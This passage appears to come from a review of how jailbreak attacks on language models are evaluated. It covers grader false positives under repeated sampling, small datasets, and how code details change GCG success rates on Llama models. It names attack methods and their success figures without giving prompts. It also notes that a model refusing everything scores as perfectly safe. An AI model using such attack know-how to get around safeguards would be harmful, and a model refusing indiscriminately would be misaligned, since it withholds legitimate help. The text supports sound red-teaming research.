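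Repeated sampling makes false alarms more damaging. If a grader wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 harmless answers is 87%. Real errors are probably not independent, but Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks with many tries benefit from false alarms, and recommend checking the supposed successes by hand.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports such a check with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This calculation removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the grader missed.

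The four graders in that study were right only slightly more often than chance, but the sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers themselves and found that the HarmBench grader, one of those four, agreed with the human labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the harmful answers.

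The style of an answer can mislead a grader too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven grader models in *Safer or Luckier?* and found that apologetic wording alone could shift judgements by up to 98% when graders chose the safer of two sources. Using several graders helps only partly, because they can share the same weakness.

### Small datasets and differences in code

Many comparisons use too few requests to separate similar attacks. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 25 successes on 50 requests, the interval would run from about 36% to 64%. These intervals don't include uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers or from an unrepresentative choice of requests.

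Small differences in code can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and permitted tokens. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single invisible space token reduced the attack's success rate by 28%.

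Boreiko and colleagues measured a success rate of only 10% for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B without a perplexity limit. Beyer and colleagues' higher figures count a request as a success if any of many tries worked, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Differences in safety instructions and graders may account for some of the rest. Treating both results as "GCG's success rate" would give a misleading picture of the model.

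### Whether the field can measure progress

Rando and colleagues argue that these problems make progress harder to measure for language models than it was for images, where evaluations were already often wrong. Companies can update a closed model without notice, so a later test may be of a different system. A defence may score well because its output filter resembles the grader, even if both miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score on these tests, so testers also have to measure how useful the model remains, which has no single agreed score.

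Rando and colleagues also consider arguments against their view. Researchers may have stopped using artificial limits because they now study real attackers, as critics of pixel distances had asked. Preventing one kind of answer in every context may be easier than classifying every image correctly. Newer models also seem harder to attack than older ones, but Rando and colleagues reply that this may be progress against typical attacks and not the worst ones.

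They propose separating research that aims to understand robustness from work that aims to expose dangers in deployed systems. The first should use narrow problems with exact rules, even if the rules are artificial. In the second, a working attack can be valuable without a matched budget or an exact definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that a single harmful answer, checked by a person, proves that a model can fail, but that comparing how often two models fail requires the same definition of success and the same number of tries.
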